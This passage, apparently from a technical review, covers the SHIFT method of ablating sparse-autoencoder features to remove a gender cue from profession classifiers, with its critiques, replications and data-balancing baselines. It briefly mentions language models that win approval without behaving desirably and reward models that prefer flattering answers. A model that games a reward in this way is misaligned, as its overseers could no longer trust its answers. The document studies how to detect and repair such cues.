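The vectors $v_i$ are the features' directions, each of length one, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is. The bias $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the features and the bias fail to reproduce. Training minimizes

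$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction without the error term. The second term makes activity costly, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few features.

Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders for Pythia-70M, one for the word embeddings and three for each of its six layers. They used about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of coordinates in the activation. On average, between 3 and 215 features were active on a token, depending on the autoencoder.

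Zero-ablating feature $i$ subtracts $f_i(x)v_i$ from the activation at every token. This leaves the error term in place, along with any part of the gender cue that it contains. Measurements by Marks and colleagues imply that the error is 17% of the variance in one attention layer, slightly above the 15% mentioned earlier. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which develops specialized autoencoders for rare concepts, maps the features and error terms behind a *Bias in Bios* classifier on Pythia-70M, once with a general autoencoder and once with a specialized one.

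To compare features with neurons, Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers from an online community to rate how interpretable each unit was, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Among the 30 units with the largest effects on the profession classifier, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5. A high rating means that a person could make sense of the unit, but their description of it could still be wrong.

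### Estimating each feature's effect

Nobody could read more than 600,000 features, so the next step is to find the few that influence the classifier. For a biography $x$ with profession $y$, let $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$ be the classifier's loss, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct profession. The indirect effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in this loss when the feature goes to zero:

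$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid \text{do}(a=0)) - m(x).$$

The "do" means the researcher sets the value by hand while the rest of the network runs as usual. A large positive effect means the classifier relies on the feature to get the training label right. On an ambiguous set, this applies equally to gender and profession features.

Computing the effect exactly takes a separate run of the network for every feature. Attribution patching approximates it with the gradient, which one backward pass gives for all features at once:

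$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = -a\, m'(a).$$

This assumes that the loss changes along a straight line as the feature goes to zero. Integrated gradients drops the assumption and averages the gradient at ten points on the way:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = -a \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} m'(\alpha a), \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9\}.$$

The difference can be large when a classifier is confident. Suppose the logit of the correct profession equals the activation $a$ of a single feature, and $a=5$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-a})$, and zeroing the feature raises it by 0.69. Attribution patching estimates a rise of only 0.03, because the loss is almost flat at $a=5$. Integrated gradients gives 0.81, which is somewhat too high but would not cause anyone to overlook the feature.

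Attribution patching did better in practice than this example suggests. Marks and colleagues compared both approximations with exact effects on 30 sentences from a grammar task. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients was much more accurate. They used integrated gradients for the experiments.

Even exact effects can mislead if several features carry the same cue. If a second feature also adds 5 to the logit, zeroing either one alone raises the loss by 0.007, while zeroing both raises it by 0.69. Ranking features by their individual effects could therefore miss features that matter together.

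### The experiment

Marks and colleagues applied SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to the linear probe on Pythia-70M described at the start. They chose the training settings to make the unrepaired classifier and the oracle as good as possible, and did not tune those settings for SHIFT.

They first summed each feature's estimated effects over the tokens of a biography, then averaged the sums over biographies from the ambiguous set. The 67 features whose average effect exceeded 0.1 in absolute value formed the circuit, the part of the network they would inspect. Marks (2024) describes this cutoff as arbitrary in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, a forum post about the work. The full circuit also includes estimates of how features affect one another, but the repair does not need them.

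The researchers then judged whether each of the 67 features was relevant to the profession. They looked at the passages from the Pile that activated the feature most and at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". The predicted words were sometimes the better guide, as with one feature that had no clear pattern of activity but made "himself", "beard" and "bald" more likely.

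Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, zero-ablated them throughout the network, and tested the classifier on the balanced set. They then retrained the probe on the same ambiguous biographies with the ablations in place.

The gender column in the table shows how often the answers agree with the gender labels, so 50% means no reliance on gender. The last two columns follow from the first two and are not in the paper. If profession accuracy is $P$ and agreement with gender is $G$, accuracy is $P + G - 50$ on male professors and female nurses together, and $P - G + 50$ on female professors and male nurses together.

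| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Cue agrees | Cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
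| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Ablation alone removed most of the reliance on gender. Accuracy fell by about seven points on the biographies that fit the bias and rose by 60 on those that didn't. With retraining, the classifier matched the oracle's accuracy on professions and came within three points of it on the worst group, although its training data included no female professors or male nurses.

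Agreement with gender fell slightly further after retraining, although retraining on biased data could have brought the cue back, as it did when "water" replaced "beach" and "sea" in the concept bottleneck. Retraining seems mainly to have fixed an imbalance between the two professions. After ablation, the two conflicting groups averaged 84.5% and the worse one scored 76.0%, so the other must have scored about 93%. Retraining raised the worse group to 89.0% and left the other where it was. A shifted threshold, like the one in the Gaussian example, would produce this imbalance. But moving a threshold usually lowers accuracy on one profession by as much as it raises accuracy on the other, so the probe probably also learned to use the remaining features better.

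This calculation assumes that all three reported figures come from the same four equal groups. The feature skyline's figures can't, because a worst-group score of 62.9% would require the other conflicting group to score more than 100%. That row either mixes results from different samples or contains an error, so the worst-group figures warrant some caution.

### Baselines and skylines

Concept bottleneck probing starts from the core feature instead of the spurious one. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical images. They chose 20 keywords for the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", took Pythia-70M's activation vector for each, and subtracted the average of all 20. They then scored every biography by its cosine similarity to each resulting vector and trained a linear probe on the 20 scores for each biography in the ambiguous set.

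This baseline needs no autoencoders or feature inspection, yet it raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 67.7%. Its remaining reliance on gender looks like concept leakage. The vector for "nurse" may well point partly in a female direction, and the probe can lower its loss on the ambiguous set by using that component. The baseline is still an easy first attempt for a developer who can describe the core feature in a few words.

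Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT with neurons instead of sparse features. They dropped the plan because they could interpret almost none of the neurons, and so had no basis for deciding which to ablate.

The replacement was a neuron skyline, which uses information a developer would not have. It selects the 55 neurons that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set, where gender and profession are uncorrelated, and sets them to their average values. It performed far worse than SHIFT, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

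Ablating only 55 neurons, to match the 55 features, may be too strict a test of neurons. In the grammar experiments, about 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, but it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. If gender is spread over neurons similarly, ablating 55 of them would leave much of the cue in place. The skyline shows that features are a more compact unit for this repair, but not whether a few hundred well-chosen neurons would have worked.

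The feature skyline uses the balanced set to select 55 features from the circuit by their effect on predicting gender. It scored almost the same as SHIFT on profession and gender, which suggests that the researchers' judgements were about as good as a selection based on labelled data. The skyline is not an upper limit, because it selects features for their effect on gender regardless of how much each one helps predict profession.

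The comparison leaves out simpler ways to use the same knowledge. Someone who has concluded that the classifier relies on pronouns and names could delete those words from the biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this dataset makes the task easy.

### The published version

The version that Marks and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 adds a second language model, Gemma-2-2B, and uses Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that other researchers had already trained and released. Reusing these avoids the need to train new autoencoders, which was the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. In the grammar experiments, it again took far fewer features than neurons to explain the model's performance. About 500 features and error terms explained most of Gemma's performance, while around 50,000 neurons were needed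 to explain half of it.

The published paper also adds the division by the number of steps that was missing from the preprint's formula for integrated gradients, and it rewords the main claim. In the preprint, the main claim was that SHIFT works without disambiguating labels and even without knowing the unintended signal in advance. The published introduction contrasts SHIFT, which identifies the signal through interpretability and human judgement, with earlier work that isolates it using disambiguating data.

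### The argument from missing labels

The case for SHIFT over a data fix rests on five premises:

1. In some tasks, the cue and the label agree on every labelled example that a developer can obtain.
2. Methods that need disambiguating labels cannot repair a classifier in such a task.
3. Two classifiers can give the same answers on these examples and still compute them from different features.
4. A person who knows the task can recognize the irrelevant features without labelled counterexamples.
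5. Ablating those features leaves enough of the core feature for the classifier to work.

For the first premise, Marks and colleagues cite classes that come from different sources and language models trained on human feedback, where a model that behaves desirably and one that merely wins approval might earn the same reward in training. Their *Bias in Bios* experiment only simulates such a case.

The second premise follows from the underdetermination argument. It rules out reweighting and group DRO, but not every alternative to SHIFT, because concept bottleneck probing and explanation penalties don't need disambiguating labels either.

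*Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* turns the third premise into a general problem. Let $D$ be the full range of inputs for a task and $D_a$ the ambiguous part of it. Two classifiers satisfy $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every $x$ in $D_a$, but one is more accurate on $D$. The developer must identify the more accurate one without any labelled example on which they disagree. She may look at unlabelled inputs outside $D_a$ in the relaxed version of the problem, but not in the hard version. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard version, with one classifier to judge instead of two.

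A commenter on the post disputed this. The researchers had trained and interpreted their features with the Pile, which surely contains passages about female professors and male nurses. Such passages help show that a feature responds to "she" and not to nursing, so the commenter thought the experiment was closer to the relaxed version. The paper acknowledges that interpretation used additional unlabelled text, but stresses that this text included no further labels and no further biographies from the dataset.

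Marks replied that the extra text was probably not essential. He expected that the researchers could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone, because a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognize there. They could not have ruled out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when the pronouns refer to a nurse, but he considered this far-fetched. He acknowledged that such hypotheses might be harder to rule out with larger models and subtler behaviour, but he saw no fundamental reason why disambiguating examples should be necessary.

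The reply is convincing for pronouns, but it is an untested prediction. It also addresses only how the features are interpreted, and the autoencoders learned those features from the Pile too. An autoencoder trained on the ambiguous set alone might not separate gender from profession. Suppose an activation always contains two perpendicular directions of strength 1, one for "female" and one for "nurse". Two separate features have a total activity of 2, while one merged feature along their sum gives the same activation with an activity of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The penalty on activity therefore favours the merged feature, and ablating it would remove both gender and profession. Words such as "she" and "RN" occupy different positions in a text, which would limit merging in early layers, but later layers combine information from the whole biography.

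The experiment suggests that a developer doesn't need labelled examples of female professors, but she still needs a model and an autoencoder trained on enough varied text to represent gender and profession separately. This requirement is usually easy to meet for text classifiers built on pretrained language models. It may be harder to meet for a specialized kind of medical scan that exists only in the biased dataset.

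The fourth premise is the most likely to fail on other tasks. The people who judged the features had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the cue, so their success is weak evidence that someone without that knowledge would notice it. Pronouns and names are also unusually easy to recognize. Marks describes the interpretation as trivial in this case and expects it to fail in a harder case, where one classifier identifies true statements and the other identifies statements that intelligent people believe. The two classifiers agree on statements that people can judge reliably. A person inspecting the second classifier might find a feature that is active on true statements and be unable to tell whether it represents truth or belief. Marks is more optimistic about a classifier that should report whether a diamond is still in a vault but has learned to report whether the security camera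 shows one, because features about cameras would be easier to spot.

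## Control experiments and repeats of sparse-feature ablation

SHIFT raised the accuracy of a biased probe on Pythia-70M nearly to that of an oracle, but most of the spurious cue in the dataset came from a few pronouns, titles and names. Later experiments tested whether the repair needed sparse features and how well it worked with larger models, other cues and other autoencoders.

### Deleting words instead of features

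One critic of the experiment tried a much simpler repair. They deleted pronouns, possessives such as "her" and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained a new probe on the same ambiguous set, using activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M. On balanced data, this probe was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% on its worst group. SHIFT with retraining had reached 93.1% and 89.0%, but it needed a set of autoencoders and a person to judge 67 features.

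These figures overstate the match, because SHIFT repaired a probe on layer 4, where deleting the words gave only 86.5% overall accuracy. A developer with only the ambiguous set would probably not know that layer 1 was the better choice, since a probe on either layer should do well on biographies with the same bias. The critic's deletions also left first names in the text. Later layers may turn those names into a clearer signal of gender, which could explain the lower accuracy on layer 4, but nobody has tested this.

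The task hardly needs a language model. The critic also trained probes on averages of another model's word embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to words before processing them further. A probe trained on the ambiguous biographies without gendered words was 92.7% accurate, compared with 89% for an oracle trained on the original text. The difference comes from a single random seed and may be luck. But averaging discards word order, so a probe can evidently distinguish nurses from professors by which words appear.

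A reply to the critique accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but distinguished between working as intended and beating simpler methods. SHIFT did work as intended: ablation could have left enough of the gender cue for the retrained probe to pick up again, but it didn't.

SHIFT may have succeeded on the biographies only because ablating its gender features amounts to deleting gendered words. If so, SHIFT and word deletion would fail on the same tasks. According to the reply, this makes it shaky to defend SHIFT by arguing that word deletion is a trick that will fail on harder tasks, while SHIFT has no reason to fail there.

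The reply also points out that inspecting features, as SHIFT does, can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing the cue beforehand. This is a good reason to inspect features but a weaker reason to ablate them, since the developer could still delete the words after finding the cue.

### Ablating only at the embeddings

If SHIFT has mostly the same effect as deleting words, the features closest to the input should matter most. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* by ablating gender features in different parts of Pythia-70M. Just after the embedding layer, each activation depends on only one word, so ablating a feature there is close to editing the word.

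| Where gender features are ablated | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embeddings only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
| Layer 4 only, with a TopK autoencoder | 90% |

The critic found the same pattern among the 55 features that Marks and colleagues had ablated. Ablating all 55 had given 88.5% accuracy overall and 76.0% on the worst group. Ablating only the ten embedding features, which are at the word level, gave nearly the same accuracy, 85.6% overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

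Ablating the embedding features alone closes about 76% of the gap between the original probe's 61.9% and the oracle's 93.0%. Ablating the other features alone closes about 71%, and ablating all of them together closes about 86%, so the two effects overlap heavily. This would make sense if the later gender features mostly pass on information from the embedding features.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words. A TopK autoencoder allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each token, and one such autoencoder at layer 4 did better than 16 of the older kind spread across the model. By layer 4 the network has combined information from different words. But the gender features there may be active only on "she" and "he", so the result doesn't show that ablation can remove a cue spread across whole sentences. The reply to the critique described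 the results without embedding features as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

### Repeats on larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the profession experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have roughly 30 and 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The paper also reports results for Pythia, but its SHIFT figures for that model match the original ones exactly, so only the Gemma results are clearly new. CircuitLasso in the table is the paper's own method for choosing features.

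| Classifier | 2B, overall | 2B, worst group | 9B, overall | 9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
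| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

With retraining, SHIFT matches the oracle on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Concept bottleneck probing also matches it on Gemma-2-9B, without using an autoencoder. Yin and colleagues do not report the spread of these figures across training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. On Gemma-2-9B, every repair that includes training the final classifier does about as well as it could, so the task no longer distinguishes good methods from adequate ones. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT still leads concept bottleneck probing by nearly six points on the worst group.

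Ablation without retraining did much worse than on Pythia, where it reached 88.5% overall. The remaining use of gender can't be the main reason, because the gender scores were already close to 50% (51.6% for the smaller model and 52.8% for the larger one).

The ablation may have shifted the threshold towards one profession, as it seems to have done to a lesser extent on Pythia. If the ablated classifier ignores gender, it should be equally accurate for men and women in the same profession. On Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy would then be 43.7% for one profession and would have to be about 100% for the other to give an overall accuracy of 72.8%.

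The same calculation for Gemma-2-9B gives 67.9% for one profession and about 86% for the other. If only the threshold had moved, the favoured profession should have scored at least as well as under the oracle, so the ablation probably damaged the core feature too. These estimates are rough because some of the reported gender and worst-group scores can't come from the same four equal groups. A direct test would refit only the probe's offset on the ambiguous set after ablation, keeping its weights fixed. If accuracy rose to the level reached by full retraining, the shifted threshold would account for all of the lost accuracy.

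### Choosing features by sparse regression

SHIFT estimates each feature's effect by running gradients back through the language model, which takes longer as the model grows. CircuitLasso needs only the activations. For each biography, it averages the autoencoder's features $z$ at one layer over all the tokens, and then fits a classifier with a penalty on absolute weights:

$$\min_w \; \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\, w^\top z_n\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| .$$

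The penalty drives most weights to or near zero. A person inspects the features with the largest remaining weights and sets those related to gender to zero. This took 107 seconds of computing on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and 47 seconds on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 371.

These times exclude the time a person spends reading the features, which may well be longer than the computing time. On the larger model, CircuitLasso selected 59 features and SHIFT selected 71. If each feature took one minute to read, CircuitLasso would save about 12 minutes of reading and 13 minutes of computing, but about an hour of reading would remain. The computing time saved would matter more to a developer who repairs many classifiers or works with a much larger model.

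Another difference is that CircuitLasso trains a classifier on the features themselves, rather than editing the activations that an existing probe uses. This keeps any part of the gender cue in the reconstruction error out of the classifier's input, but the developer has to give up the original probe and any useful information in the error.

On ambiguous data, the penalty has the weakness that Hong and colleagues described for correlated features. The regression could keep one gender feature and drop four others. The person would then never see those four, and a retrained classifier could use them. The regression could also drop features about nursing because gender predicts the label just as well, leaving too little to classify with once the gender features are removed. Neither problem seems to have been serious here after retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, the gender score rose from 50.7% to 52.8%,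 while profession accuracy reached the oracle's 95.1%.

### An automated removal score

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test for comparing autoencoders. They train a probe on ambiguous data, ablate features linked to the cue and measure how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieves on balanced data:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

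Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the oracle's accuracy. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the ablated probe is as accurate as the oracle. The original experiment on Pythia would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9) \approx 0.86$ before retraining.

To choose features without a person, Karvonen and colleagues first calculate how much each one contributes to the probe's decision:

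$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}}).$$

The first factor compares the feature's direction $d$ with the probe's weights $P$ to give the effect of one unit of the feature on the output. The second is the difference in the feature's average activity between the two classes, so a feature that is equally active in both classes scores zero. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judges the highest-scoring features using much the same evidence that people used in SHIFT. Its agreement with the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The prompt lists the concepts to look for, so the task is only to recognize a known cue.

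A faster version skips the judge and picks the features that contribute most to a separate probe for the cue. This version uses labels for the cue, as the feature skyline did in the original experiment. It measures how well an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but not whether a developer who lacks those labels could find the right features.

The score also misses some important differences because it is based on overall accuracy. On Pythia, the embedding features alone would score 0.76 and the remaining features 0.71, although their worst-group accuracies differ by 14 points. Without the judge, even an autoencoder with random weights did relatively well on a related score, which measures whether ablating features for one class affects only that class. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its roughly 9,000 active features per token, far more than a trained autoencoder has. A good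 score alone therefore does not show that a person could have understood the features.

### Other cues and probes that ignored gender

A classifier needs repair only if it relies on the spurious cue, and the probes on Gemma-2-2B did not always do so. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe on large batches of ambiguous biographies, its answers agreed with gender less than 55% of the time. With smaller batches, the probe used both signals but still relied more on profession. On balanced data, it was 86% accurate on profession and 64% on gender.

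The researchers needed a probe with room for improvement, so they reversed the task on this model. Ablating profession features raised gender accuracy to 83%, the best result from any of their autoencoders. This is a reasonable test of whether an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but no one repairing a classifier would want to remove profession and keep gender.

The batch-size result also suggests that changing the training settings may help as much as an ablation. But without disambiguating data, a developer couldn't tell which settings had this effect. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the unrepaired probe on the same language model scored only 4.1% on its worst group.

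Karvonen and colleagues used Amazon reviews to test a cue that is less tied to individual words. The two labels were the type of product and the reviewer's opinion. An ambiguous set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. Deleting a short list of words should work less well here, because there are many more opinion words than pronouns, and a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of the next one.

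On Gemma-2-2B, the removal score separated better autoencoders from worse ones, much as it had on the biographies. Karvonen and colleagues left Pythia out because its probes were poor at recognizing the type of product. The results make it more likely that ablation can handle cues other than gender, but they don't include a comparison with word deletion, which the reply to the critique had suggested making on this dataset.

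### When the autoencoder misses part of the cue

An ablation can remove only what the autoencoder has learned to represent. *Decoding Dark Matter* shows this by cutting Pythia's autoencoders from 32,768 features each to 4,096, which probably leaves out some gender-related features. SHIFT then reached only 80.5% accuracy overall and 48.6% on the worst group. Retraining on the ambiguous set raised worst-group accuracy to 57.1%, but the probe's agreement with gender stayed at about 69%. The gender information that the autoencoders failed to capture remained in the reconstruction error, where the probe could still use it.

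Training the cut-down autoencoders further on more relevant text repaired most of the damage. A search program used five biographies to retrieve similar passages from the Pile, 8 million tokens in all, and the autoencoders trained on these once. Worst-group accuracy rose to 78.8% with ablation alone and to 88.5% with ablation and a retrained probe. The retrieved text needs no labels, so a developer with an ambiguous dataset could do the same.

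The benefit of training on the retrieved text is harder to judge for the full-size autoencoders. It appeared to raise worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before the probe was retrained, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% afterwards. In this paper, the features to ablate were chosen by their effect on predicting gender in the balanced set, and the number of features by profession accuracy on development data. Yet the baseline figures are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgements. If the baseline comes from their experiment, the two results differ in how features were selected as well as in the autoencoder, and part of the gain may come from the balanced labels.

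How an autoencoder learns its features also affects the repair. Karvonen and colleagues found that two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, scored higher than the standard autoencoder, with the best results at 20 to 100 active features per token.

The removal score is now part of SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used it to evaluate a new training constraint. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it in an activation and one for adding it to the reconstruction. Aligned training fixes their inner product at 1, which prevents them from drifting apart. On Pythia-160M, this improved the removal score at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training did slightly better with up to about 110 active features per token, and aligned training did better above that. A failed repair may therefore result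 from the particular autoencoder used, so it is sensible to try another.

### Ablations across training seeds

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features. This is a practical problem for SHIFT, because a person's judgment of a feature applies only to the autoencoder that learned it. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating a feature in one autoencoder has the same effect as ablating its closest counterpart in another. The tests used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors.

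Li paired the features by the similarity of their directions and ablated each member of a pair separately. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta\rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the first change.

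Li tested whether ablations carried over between matched features from five autoencoders, using 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller autoencoder. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features or gave the second autoencoder random directions, so chance does not explain the passes. But most ablations failed to carry over in the first two settings. Of the 640 features sampled in each setting, 50, 211 and 368 respectively passed in all four of the other autoencoders.

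Similar directions are not enough, because two features can add the same direction on different parts of an image. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ that of the features' activity across image patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activity. With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.6$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.86, far above the limit, although the directions nearly coincide. This cheaper measure correctly predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of the pairs, so a developer could use it to check which old verdicts still apply.

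Li tested features in image models one at a time, which is a stricter test than SHIFT needs to pass, because SHIFT removes features as a group. If one autoencoder has separate features for "she" and "her" and another divides female pronouns differently, the effect of ablating any single feature might not carry over, but removing all the gender features could still have the same effect in both. Researchers could test this by repeating the whole SHIFT procedure with several autoencoders and comparing worst-group accuracies. Until someone does that, developers can avoid the problem by using one fixed autoencoder, such as one from Gemma Scope, and treating conclusions about its features as specific to it.

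### Readable features with little effect

A feature can have a clear meaning and still contribute almost nothing to a classifier's answer. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. It reached 92.2% accuracy on test images. Sharma then trained an autoencoder on the classifier's last set of image features and picked eight autoencoder features that seemed to represent recognizable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

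Zeroing a feature everywhere in the image never changed the predicted aircraft and lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average. Blurring the corresponding part of the photograph and its immediate surroundings lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed the prediction in 22% of cases. Blurring a random region of the same size changed it in 4.5%. The difference was largest for a feature that responded to flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wings. Blurring that region changed the prediction in 54% of cases, while zeroing the feature lowered the logit by only 0.012.

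The most likely explanation is that other features also represent the wing, so the classifier still has plenty of evidence after losing one of them. The blur removes all of that evidence at once, along with some of the aircraft around the wing, so the two interventions are not equivalent. Sharma also chose features for their appearance and variety, whereas SHIFT ranks them by effect and ablates dozens together. The result therefore does not refute SHIFT, but it shows a risk in shortening the procedure. If someone searches an autoencoder for a feature that looks like a hospital tag and ablates only that one, the classifier may still use the tag.

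### Ablation during fine-tuning and in reward models

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead applies the ablation while a language model learns a new task, to keep it from learning the cue. The theory section's invented classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the core feature $c$ and the cue $s$, shows why the timing matters. If $s$ is zero throughout training, the training loss has no gradient with respect to the cue's weight, so that weight stays at its initial value.

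If the weight on $s$ starts at 0, as it might in a model that has not been trained on the task, the developer can switch the ablation off after training and the classifier will still not use $s$. But if the weight is already 8, as in the biased classifier, it will still be 8 when the ablation ends, unless weight decay has shrunk it. Ablation during training is therefore better suited to preventing reliance on a cue than to removing reliance that already exists. It doesn't fix the leak either, because training can still increase the weight on a feature such as $c + 0.5s$. In a deep network, earlier layers could also learn to pass the cue along in directions that the ablation does not cover.

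Reward models would be a harder test for either kind of ablation. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and it may learn to prefer answers that agree with the user over answers that are correct. The critic of the biography experiment suggested ablating the features behind this preference, and knew of nobody who had tried it. Deleting words would help little, because the same sentence can be flattering in reply to one user and simply true in reply to another. The features would also be hard to judge by inspection, because one that is active on agreement may respond to flattery, correctness or both.

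## Comparisons with retraining on cleaner data

A developer who has some examples in which the spurious cue and the correct label disagree can rebalance the data without intervening directly on the model's internals. An internal fix is worthwhile only if it works better than rebalancing, or as well with less effort. The main data fixes differ in how many examples someone has to label for the cue and in how much of the model they retrain.

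### Balancing the groups

A variant of the theory section's invented example shows what balancing does. Let the core feature $c$ again have mean $y$ and variance 1, but suppose that the model can read the cue $a$ exactly. If cue and label conflict in a share $q$ of the training examples, the best classifier has the logit

$$2c + a\,\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

In Waterbirds, $q = 0.05$ and the second term is about ±2.9. The classifier is right 99% of the time when cue and label agree and 32% of the time when they conflict. In a balanced set, $q = 0.5$, the second term disappears, and accuracy is 84% in both cases. As $q$ approaches zero, the size of the term grows without limit. An ambiguous set can't be rebalanced because it has no examples in which cue and label conflict.

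In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of balancing groups in the training data. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often, so the network sees images from rare groups many times. Both methods need a cue label for every training image. Idrissi and colleagues also tried balancing classes instead of groups, which needs only the ordinary class labels.

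Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which probably explains why 224 training images were enough for Waterbirds.

Reweighting is more fragile than subsampling. Unregularized logistic regression on perfectly separable classes converges to the boundary with the largest margin, and no set of positive weights changes that boundary. Subsampling can change it by removing some of the examples that define the margin. The deep networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularized models, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with subsampling across four datasets.

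### Training for the worst group

Group DRO uses the same cue labels to concentrate training on whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this fails on its own with large networks, because they can fit every training example. All the groups then have a training loss near zero, so none stands out as the worst, and the rare groups do badly only on new examples. Strong weight decay or early stopping prevents this perfect fit, and with either of them, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on a language task and two image tasks.

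Group DRO's flexibility helps when the cue affects only a small part of the data. In one dataset tested by Idrissi and colleagues, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue, a negation word, appears in about 7% of the training examples. Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with about 69% for both kinds of group balancing. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing gives up too much useful data to remove such a mild correlation.

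### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training data for the cue. They train a network briefly and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second network in which those examples count $\lambda$ times as much:

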